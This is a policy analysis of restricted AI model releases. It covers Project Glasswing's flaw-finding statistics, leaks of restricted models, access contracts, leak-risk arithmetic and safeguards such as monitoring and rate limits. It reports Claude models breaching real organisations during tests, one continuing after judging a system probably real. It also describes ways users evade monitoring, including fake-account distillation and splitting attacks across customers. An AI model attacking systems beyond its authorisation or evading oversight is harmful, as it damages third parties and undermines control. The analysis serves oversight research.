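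This work partly supports staged release, because adaptation takes time and a delay can provide it. It also implies that a delay does little good without a plan for using it. *Beyond the Binary* calls for investment in public understanding and in institutions that can monitor and respond to misuse. These are sensible long-term aims, but few institutions could achieve them in the four to seven months that AISI's estimate allows. A delay of that length suits tasks that someone can already identify, fund and finish, such as the GPT-2 studies by OpenAI's partners.

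### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use a restricted release for preparation. It was meant to let defenders use Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports widely used open-source software. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

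The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic required all of them to meet its security standards first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic has published two sets of results that are easy to confuse. The partners searched their own software, while Anthropic searched open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers.

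### What the partners found

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

Anthropic published much larger numbers in October, when it merged Glasswing into a wider access programme. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the figures came from only 33 organisations, and that more than 9,300 patches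 had come out so far. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the total had been patched.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed a limited number of partners. That estimate is plausible if the remaining partners, well over 100 of them, used the model about as much as those who answered, but too high if the heaviest users were also the most likely to reply.

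All of these numbers come from Anthropic or from partners reporting to it. The project's most impressive number, 129,000, has the least public evidence behind it. Outsiders cannot check it because the partners have good reasons not to describe flaws in their own products before they fix them.

### What happened in open-source software

The open-source results are easier to follow because Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of them. The May figures for reports and patches also appear in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The table compares the May counts with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

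| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Most of the suspected flaws never reached a maintainer. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

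Maintainers patched 532 more flaws between the two dates, or about 100 a month. Reports arrived much faster, and the number without a known patch roughly tripled. Maintainers patched around 3% of open reports each month, compared with 15% in the example above. At 3% a month, defenders would fix about 11% of the flaws in four months and 17% in six.

The real rate is probably somewhat better. Some reports needed no patch because they were mistaken or repeated earlier ones, and Anthropic says it misses some patches because maintainers do not always announce them. In May it also pointed out that many reports were recent. That explained less by November, when about 88% of the reported flaws still had no known patch. By then nearly seven months had passed since the launch, which is at the far end of AISI's range for an open-weight equivalent.

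Maintainers at first patched the most dangerous flaws at a somewhat higher rate. By 22 May they had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic put the average time to patch such a flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws that already have a patch, and in a programme a few weeks old those are bound to be the ones that were quick to fix.

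### How good were the reports?

By May the outside firms, with some help from Anthropic, had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 62.4% of all the findings. The rest were either false or less serious than the model had estimated. By November the share of reviewed findings that the firms considered real had risen to 94.2%.

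Anthropic explains that the last figure includes flaws someone else had already reported, and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker could not normally reach the code. The figure can therefore count findings as successes for the model even when they are of no use to the project.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, he had analysed 34 of them by early November and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that the other nine were still awaiting assessment.

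Other evidence is more favourable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a check of 97 high- and critical-severity findings that an early version of a new scanning service made in 48 projects. Professional testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a major encryption library, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but found Anthropic's as good as people's, and sometimes better.

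Stenberg's experience and the check of 97 findings do not necessarily conflict. Curl is a single project whose maintainers know exactly which inputs they consider dangerous, and an outside tester may accept a report that a maintainer would dismiss. The maintainer's opinion is the better guide to whether a report reduces risk, because the maintainer has to do the fixing.

### What independent observers could check

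VulnCheck, which sells information about software vulnerabilities, has followed the project since April. Patrick Garrity, a researcher there, searched public records for flaws credited to Anthropic and found 442 with a CVE number, an identifier in the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. These made up about 0.5% of the CVEs published in 2026 up to that point. Garrity knew of only two of the 442 that attackers had exploited.

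Garrity also went through the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside its dashboard. He found 217 entries marked as fixed, compared with 629 patches on the dashboard. VulnCheck says that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so delay may explain some of the difference, and his own count of CVEs is already twice the ledger's number of fixes. His comparison of the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is also a little unfair to the maintainers, who never received most of those findings. But Anthropic's figures also support his main complaint, that discovery has far outpaced repair.

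VulnCheck takes the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number might equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project. Flaws that remain secret do not appear in the catalogue. The record of exploitation is therefore as hard to interpret as the quiet forums after GPT-2.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but found the data suspicious, since almost none had a patch and Anthropic would not release the details. The ledger partly addresses his objection to the secrecy. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, before it reveals the description. Outsiders can later recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered the description.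 But they cannot tell from a hash whether an unrevealed finding is serious, or even real.

### The missing comparison

None of these numbers shows what would have happened without the restricted release. Defenders might have found many of the same flaws with models that were already public. If Anthropic had instead released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it, and so would many more defenders.

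The closest thing to a comparison comes from Mozilla, which develops the web browser Firefox. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model. But the two searches covered different versions of the browser, and Anthropic does not say whether Mozilla put the same amount of work into each.

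Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic cites outside evidence that it was stronger when it appeared, including AISI's report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks. If attackers could already find the same flaws with a public model, the effective delay was zero.

The extra time that defenders gained from the restriction on Mythos Preview probably varied from flaw to flaw. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. If so, the restriction would have given defenders no extra time for the easier flaws and several months for the hardest. Anthropic's totals do not separate the two kinds, so they cannot show how many flaws defenders fixed in the time gained from the restriction.

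### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding a flaw makes people safer only once someone fixes it or blocks the attack another way. If maintainers patch about 100 flaws a month, they will patch about 400 in four months, whether the model finds 5,000 or 50,000. The extra findings help only if they lead maintainers to fix flaws that are more dangerous than the ones they would otherwise have fixed.

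Reports of software flaws can also do harm. Maintainers have to read them, and dismissing false reports takes time away from real ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A large collection of unpatched flaws is also valuable to thieves, and each new report creates another copy of the information. Anthropic follows the software industry's usual practice of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but if an overloaded volunteer can't meet it, attackers may learn about the flaw before there is a patch.

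A patch also carries a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, then attack people who have not yet updated. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and warns that this does not mean many people have installed it. The company acknowledged in May that a period when flaws are found quickly and fixed slowly "presents new risks".

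The case for searching anyway is that attackers will find many of these flaws themselves once they have a similar model. A defender who knows about a flaw can at least restrict access to the affected system. General precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, also help against unpatched flaws. This argument is strongest for organisations that control their own software. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a public model. That is more than three times as many as the open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers.

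In May Anthropic announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help open-source maintainers sort through vulnerability reports. In October it launched a free scanner for projects that ask for it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 suspected flaws it had found and did not have enough people to check the rest. The scanner therefore sends its findings to maintainers without human review, and no 90-day deadline applies unless Anthropic later validates them. This removes the queue at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the findings. The company says the service is for teams with time to investigate more findings, which leaves out the overloaded projects where reported flaws are likely to wait longest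 for a patch.

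## Why is it hard to trust the people who are given access?

In a restricted release, the developer depends on its recipients to prevent harm. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic needed every one of about 200 organisations to use the model for defence and to keep it away from everybody else. Trust of this kind has at least five parts:

- Identity: the recipient is the person or organisation it claims to be.
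- Intent: it wants the model for the purpose it has stated.
- Competence: it can use the model without causing harm by accident.
- Security: it can protect the model, or the login details, from thieves and from dishonest staff.
- Constancy: all of this stays true after the developer has finished vetting.

Any one of the five parts can fail even when the other four are sound. A passport check does not stop a burglar from robbing an honest recipient, and the people who work in a well-guarded laboratory may still plan to do harm. If a developer were 95% sure of each part, and the parts were independent, it could be only about 77% sure that all five were sound.

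### Identity and intent

Developers do not always know who their customers are, even when those customers pay. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic acknowledged that customer verification varies by access channel and that this may limit its ability to keep out malicious users, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that Anthropic also warned that people might seek jobs there under a false identity and that outsiders might put pressure on its employees. Companies list such risks for investors whether or not they have happened, so the filing is not evidence that anyone has done this. But an impostor could use the same deception to get a job at an organisation that already has access to a model, rather than inventing a plausible organisation and applying for access.

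Bad intent is better documented. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The case shows that a hostile user can keep an account until their activity gives them away, though it was not a failure of a vetted programme, because Claude Code was an ordinary commercial product.

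Vetting for intent is especially hard when good and bad uses look the same. A defender and an attacker can both ask a model to find the flaws in a program. The researchers at the Middlebury Institute who fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing did what OpenAI feared extremists would do, and their work counted as research because of who they were and what they did with the results. A developer can confirm that an applicant works at a university, but it largely has to take the applicant's word for what they intend to do with the model.

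### What the GPT-2 partners agreed to

A contract is the usual way to make an applicant's promises more reliable. OpenAI negotiated one with the institutions that studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. The agreement allowed OpenAI to give some partners the model itself and also to offer a secure interface for generating samples. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* summarizes the terms.

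| Subject | Terms | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Internal research only, for purposes approved separately for each partner; no commercial use | Tells an honest partner where the limits are |
| Transfer | No passing the model to third parties | Discourages casual sharing; gives OpenAI a claim if a partner shares it |
| Reporting | An update every four weeks and a written report at the end | May reveal a problem while OpenAI can still respond |
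| Publication | Manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before submission; OpenAI can withhold approval only on safety grounds | Can stop dangerous findings before they spread |
| Liability | Unlimited for the partner, significantly limited for OpenAI | Decides who pays afterwards; may encourage care |
| Termination | At the end of the evaluation period, after 30 days' notice from either side, or after a serious breach that the partner leaves uncorrected for 30 days | Ends the right to use the model |

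The publication clause did the most to prevent harm, because OpenAI could read a paper and object before anyone else saw it. It also protected the partners, because OpenAI could not block a study merely for having embarrassing results, although OpenAI decided what counted as a safety ground. The clause offered no protection against someone who did not intend to submit a paper.

The limits on use and transfer depend on people keeping their promises. A scientist who might casually send a model to a friend at another university may well stop on learning that the agreement forbids it, but the agreement will not stop someone who has already decided to leak the model.

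The reporting clause relies on the partner's own account of its work. A partner that lost control of the model the day after sending an update could also wait almost four weeks, until the next update was due, to report the loss.

Unlimited liability, which looks like the toughest term in the agreement, mainly settles who is to blame after the harm has happened, though fear of a ruinous lawsuit might make a university guard its copy more carefully. For the threat to work, OpenAI would have to show which partner the leak came from, which is difficult if several hold identical files, and that partner would need enough money to cover the damage. The term may also put off the wrong people, since a cautious university lawyer will object to it but someone who plans to steal the model will sign anyway.

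Ending the agreement does little to restrain a partner that already has the weights. The agreement gave partners 30 days to fix a breach, but nobody can undo a leak of the weights. OpenAI's summary includes no terms on how securely partners must store the model, whether they must delete it when the agreement ends, or what happens if a partner is acquired. The individual agreements may have covered these points.

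Each agreement took extensive negotiation, and OpenAI concluded that no standard way of sharing models would suit everyone. It suggested that developers might instead vet a participant once and then give them several models on the same terms, as some genetics researchers do with data. This would save a lot of work, but the developer would rely on older and older information about the participant.

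### Two sets of leaked weights

Restrictions on access to model weights can fail quickly, as they did for Stable Diffusion and Meta's language model LLaMA. Somebody leaked Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022, twelve days into its hosted release. Stability AI had already started giving the weights to approved researchers, so copies existed outside its control. The company officially published the weights on 22 August, so the leak can have brought public access forward by only days, but the company lost the choice of when to make them public. Solaiman concludes that a developer needs safety measures and protection against leaks during a staged release.

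Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights for non-commercial use to researchers who applied. One week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, which let people get the weights without applying. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops.

LLaMA's leak mattered more than Stable Diffusion's, because Meta had not planned to give the weights to everyone. The leak let hobbyists, researchers without a university post, and spammers build on a strong model. It is as hard to establish how much misuse followed as it was with GPT-2. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses. By then Meta evidently did not think that access to weights of this kind had to stay restricted.

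A leaked file does not show why trust in the people given access failed. An approved researcher might have applied for LLaMA in order to publish it, shared it with a colleague who published it, or had it stolen. Better checks on applicants could have helped against a researcher who planned to publish the model, but not against theft.

### The report about Mythos Preview

Hosted access keeps the weights away from recipients, but outsiders may still find a way to use the model. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. The story relied on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had viewed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported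 the account, and the source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

Anthropic confirmed less than this. It told CBS News, in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had found no breach beyond those systems. VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how anyone got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. The report of access is fairly well supported, but Anthropic did not confirm it at the time, so it does not justify firm conclusions about how secure the programme was.

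In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeats Bloomberg's claim that a member of the group worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. If that is right, the partners in Project Glasswing may have done nothing wrong. A developer's list of recipients leaves out contractors' employees and counts a company with thousands of engineers as one name. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access, and that each addition made it more likely that the wrong person would get in.

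Lindner also inferred that if a random forum could reach Mythos Preview, China must already have done so, but that inference is too strong. Although a state's hackers are certainly more capable than a group of enthusiasts, the group reportedly had the advantage of a member with a contractor's access, which China's hackers may have lacked.

### Good faith without competence

An honest recipient can still do harm by mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during exercises in which they were meant to break into simulated systems. Hamit (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error involving Irregular, the outside company that helped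 to run the tests, had left a connection open. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise, and in some runs they obtained passwords and reached real data.

Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, according to Samaa TV's *Did Anthropic lose control of Claude AI?*, and Irregular began its own investigation. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their assigned task with false information about where they were. This explanation is mostly persuasive, but it doesn't account for why one model continued its attack after concluding that a system was probably real, while another stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

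The three incidents took place in only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. But the earliest dated from April, and Anthropic did not find them until late July, after OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A fourth case emerged in September. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that the same partner had built all four evaluations.

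Irregular was not a typical recipient, since it was helping Anthropic test models rather than using them for its own purposes. Still, few pairs of organisations would be better prepared for this work than a leading AI developer and a specialist in testing AI security. Both wanted the tests to be safe, and either could have checked whether the connection was closed. An electricity company trying out a model on a copy of its own network could easily make the same mistake.

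It would also have less protection against the consequences than an ordinary user. Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and additional monitoring it applies to its public models. Vetted recipients often get models with fewer safeguards too, because those safeguards would block legitimate security work. Removing them makes sense if they exist to stop malicious people, but they can also catch an honest person's mistakes. A developer that removes them because it trusts someone's intentions is also relying on that person's competence.

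Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on infrastructure that outside partners run, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That seems the right attitude for a developer, because vetting Irregular more strictly would probably not have helped. Irregular would have passed any reasonable check of its honesty and expertise.

### A recipient that changes hands

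A developer may vet a recipient carefully, but staff can later leave, projects can change, and sometimes a different company takes over. The AI coding tool Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX agreed to buy its maker, the start-up Anysphere. SpaceX is Elon Musk's company and also owns xAI, a rival of OpenAI. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX announced the $60 billion deal in June 2026, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) gives 14 August as the closing date.

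Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed shutting off access on 12 November. Until then, it would not supply Cursor with any future models, including Astra, its next one. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

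OpenAI praised Cursor's staff and did not accuse them of anything. As far as OpenAI's post shows, only the owner had changed. Even the most thorough check on Cursor in earlier years could not have established how SpaceX would behave as its owner in 2026.

OpenAI could respond because its contract with Cursor gave it a limited period in which to cancel after a change of control. But the response was slow, with the proposed shutoff coming 90 days after the takeover. OpenAI said it chose the longest notice the contract allowed to help the many developers who used its models through Cursor. The longer a recipient has had access to a model, the more its customers depend on that access, and the more disruptive it is to withdraw it. OpenAI found it much easier to withhold its next model than to take back the current ones.

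OpenAI's decision also has a less flattering explanation. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turns access to models into a competitive tool, and that OpenAI gains because its own coding product, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC also notes that developers can still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor if they pay OpenAI directly. OpenAI may well have had both motives. Outsiders can't tell from the contract which was stronger, because the right to cancel after a takeover is the same either way.

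Cursor was a commercial customer with access to widely available models, which limits the comparison with a restricted release. But a restricted release of weights would be worse in one respect. OpenAI could set a date for turning off Cursor's service, whereas if Cursor had held a copy of the weights, SpaceX would have acquired that copy along with the company.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

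OpenAI recognised in 2019 that every extra partner made a premature release of GPT-2 more likely. Suppose that a developer plans to restrict a model's weights for six months, that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking them in that time, and that the recipients are independent of one another. With n recipients, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For four recipients, the number of partner institutions OpenAI named for GPT-2, this comes to 3.9%. For 50, about as many as first received Mythos Preview, it is 39%. For 200, about as many as had access after the June expansion, it is 87%. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview on hosted servers, so the last two figures are the risk a programme of that size might have run if it had handed them out.

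The 1% is an assumption, and experience does little to confirm it. If a developer shares a model with four partners and none of them leaks it, the risk could still be as high as 53% each, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Working out how reliable the recipients would need to be is easier. For a total risk of 5%, each of four recipients could have a risk of about 1.3%. With 200 recipients, the limit falls to about 0.026% each, or 1 in 3,900, and few organisations could show that they are that reliable.

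The risk can also be calculated by counting people instead of organisations. If 5,000 people inside the recipient organisations can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 39%, the same as for 50 organisations at 1% each. A developer might therefore reduce the risk more by asking each recipient to limit access to ten named engineers than by removing a few organisations from the list.

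When a developer shares a model's weights, only the first leak matters much, because anyone can then make copies, so each new recipient adds less risk than the one before. The first adds one percentage point to the chance of a leak, but the 200th adds only about 0.14 points, because someone else would probably have leaked the model by then. The case for sharing weights with four partners instead of 50 is therefore much stronger than the case for stopping at 200 when another 50 defenders are waiting. With hosted access, later leaks still matter, because the developer can close each one as it finds it.

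### When the recipients are not independent

Recipients often share suppliers, software and staff, so one failure can affect many of them. Suppose they all use the model through one outside company, and leaks can only happen there. If that company has a 1% chance of a leak, the total risk is 1% whether there are four recipients or 200. For a given risk per recipient, this kind of sharing lowers the chance of at least one leak below what the formula gives, but a single failure exposes every recipient's access at once.

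More often, a shared supplier adds to the risk from the recipients themselves. If a contractor serving the whole programme has a 5% chance of leaking the model, the total risk with four recipients rises from 3.9% to 8.7%. With 200 recipients, it stays at about 87%. Shared suppliers therefore matter most in small programmes, where a short list of excellent recipients can make the developer feel safer than it is.

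Anthropic's test incidents are an example of dependence. One partner had built all four evaluations, so they were not four separate chances to get the safety arrangements right. Dependence can also arise when one breach helps with the next. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a claim that the Mythos group used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training. The developer also creates some dependence by using the same application form for everyone. If the form fails to detect a certain kind of liar, it fails for every such liar who applies.

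### Is a leaky gate still worth having?

Approved users can also get around a gate by sharing a screen or lending someone their login details, and developers cannot fully monitor this. Solaiman replies that even an imperfect gate is a barrier to sharing.

The leak arithmetic partly supports this reply. If the risk is spread evenly over the six months and any leak ends the delay, 50 recipients give an average effective delay of about 4.7 months. With 200 recipients, a leak will probably end the delay early, but the average is still 2.6 months. The larger group might also achieve more in that shorter time, since 200 organisations working for 2.6 months put in about 520 organisation-months of defensive work, compared with about 240 for the smaller group. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the extra organisations are as capable as the first 50, and on how much harm attackers do in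 the two months they gain.

These averages may be too optimistic. Stable Diffusion's access restrictions held for twelve days and LLaMA's for seven, which suggests the risk could be highest at the start, when a model attracts the most curiosity. But people remember these two cases because the restrictions failed so quickly, and restrictions that held for six months would not have made the news.

Restricting access also hinders some people more than others. OpenAI expected the staged release of GPT-2 to affect mainly misusers with low or moderate skills and resources. Such people usually have to wait until someone posts a model publicly, so restricting access can hinder them even after a few copies have begun to circulate privately. A well-funded intelligence service can find the recipient with the weakest security and steal the model from it. A new recipient therefore adds the most risk from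 such an attacker if it has weaker security than every existing recipient.

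## Which controls let a developer rely less on trust?

A developer needs to trust recipients less if it controls what they can do with the model. Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives that name to arrangements in which people use an AI system at arm's length, within technical and often bureaucratic limits. He compares them to laboratories that print DNA to order, which send customers the DNA but keep the printer. The laboratories screen each order because some sequences could help someone make a biological weapon.

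Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls govern who can use the model and for what. They can be built into the software, such as trained refusals, or be procedural, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. A developer needs both, because users can remove trained refusals once the weights are published, and guarding the weights doesn't prevent misuse if the model answers every request.

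### Lending a tool instead of handing over a file

A file of weights is information that people can copy, but on a suitable computer it is also a tool. Shevlane argues that developers can't make such a tool safe by withholding part of the information, because recipients either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried that it would produce offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. The model was unusable without that code, but people who found a substitute online had full use of it.

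He puts the staged release of GPT-2 in the same category. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else.

With hosted access, a developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules because every request went through its servers, and it could change the rules later.

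Hosting also lets a developer withdraw a model or narrow what it does if it turns out to do serious harm. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter account by Shevlane, refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become clear, nobody can reverse them. Outsiders can study the model while it is hosted, as researchers did when they used the API to test GPT-3 for bias and truthfulness.

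Many university laboratories can't afford to run the servers needed to host a model. Shevlane suggests a shared service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide on access.

### Identity checks

Identity checks are meant to keep out impostors. Anthropic asks individual applicants to its security programme for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. For its own programme, OpenAI also requires individuals to log in with a physical security key, a small device they must have with them. The key protects against stolen passwords and makes it harder to lend an account, though a user can still lend the key.

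Anthropic also asks for evidence of past work for its more permissive tiers, because neither check reveals what an applicant intends to do. A firm that tests clients' security might show an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* recommends sources that its reviewers can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The requirement makes it much harder to pose as a security firm, but it also favours people with a public record of their work.

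Anthropic has less independent evidence of how applicants protect their own systems. Applicants attest to measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices, so Anthropic partly relies on their word, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 partners. Anthropic can verify some measures itself. For example, a workspace in its console stays inactive until the workspace's settings meet the requirements for its tier.

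Checks can also fail without anyone lying. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to reapply. It could remove access because the models were hosted, but this prevented only future use.

### Usage logs and monitoring

Monitoring can reveal what people do with a model after the developer has vetted them. It can expose a dishonest recipient, a stolen account or a malicious employee at an honest organisation. Anthropic's security programme normally requires a person to review activity that automated systems flag.

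The main weakness of monitoring is that it can detect misuse only after some has happened. The state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025 had already broken into a few of its targets when Anthropic noticed. Monitoring also doesn't reliably distinguish attackers from defenders, because they ask for similar things, though a long record of an account's requests helps. For example, a request to find flaws in a company's login page looks ordinary by itself, but is more suspicious if the same account later asks how to hide the traces.

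That is why developers want to keep records for some time, but some of their customers object. Hospitals, banks and law firms may have promised their own clients that no outsider will store their data. OpenAI offers such customers zero data retention, which means it keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. For these customers, its safety systems used to examine each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards or disguises an attack as a series of routine research questions.

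The two companies responded differently at first. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had imposed 30-day data retention on business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing, which keeps content on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI the type and severity of a suspected problem, but not the text. OpenAI can then decide whether to act, and the customer can share the text if it wants to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

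Anthropic has since developed a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Anthropic's newest models without retention. Under the system, the customer's own staff will carry out any human review by default.

Both systems protect confidential data, but they still require some of the trust that monitoring was supposed to replace. A bank has every reason to investigate an employee who misuses a model, but if the organisation itself is dishonest, its staff would be reviewing flagged text that they wrote themselves, and the developer would have only an automated alert to go on. It is also unclear how well such systems would detect an attacker who splits the work among several customers whose records are stored separately.

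### Limits on volume and on people

A rate limit caps how many requests a user can make in a given time. It mainly hinders uses that need many answers, such as mass-producing spam or training an imitation of the model. A user can get around the limit by spreading requests across many accounts. If an imitator needs ten million answers and each account can get 10,000 a day, collecting them would take 1,000 days with one account but only a day with 1,000 accounts.

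Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes industrial-scale distillation through thousands of fake accounts, and treats it as a safety risk because someone could release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards. Rate limits therefore depend on identity checks, since an imitator can spread queries across many accounts. Anthropic has also blocked one publicly documented technique for distilling its models, but initially only for new accounts, to avoid disrupting existing customers.

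Rate limits are much less effective against someone who needs only a few good answers. A thief might want just one working way into one hospital, and a limit low enough to stop the thief would make the model useless to the hospital's own security staff.

Anthropic also limits each organisation to 75 approved users in the second of its three security tiers and 25 in the most permissive. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing or leaking access, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.7% for 75 people and 0.25% for 25. The limits keep the risk low within one organisation, but 200 organisations with 25 users each would have 5,000 users in total, as many as in that example.

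### One model with different safeguards

A developer can also relax some safeguards for people it has vetted and keep them for everyone else. Anthropic has done this with each pair of Fable and Mythos models, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic reserves some uses of its September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for approved users. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software, which Anthropic did not allow with Fable 5, but not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. Classifiers send requests for exploits to a weaker model, along with requests for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They also redirect professional research questions in the life sciences. Mythos 5.1 can answer all these requests for users with the right kind of approval.

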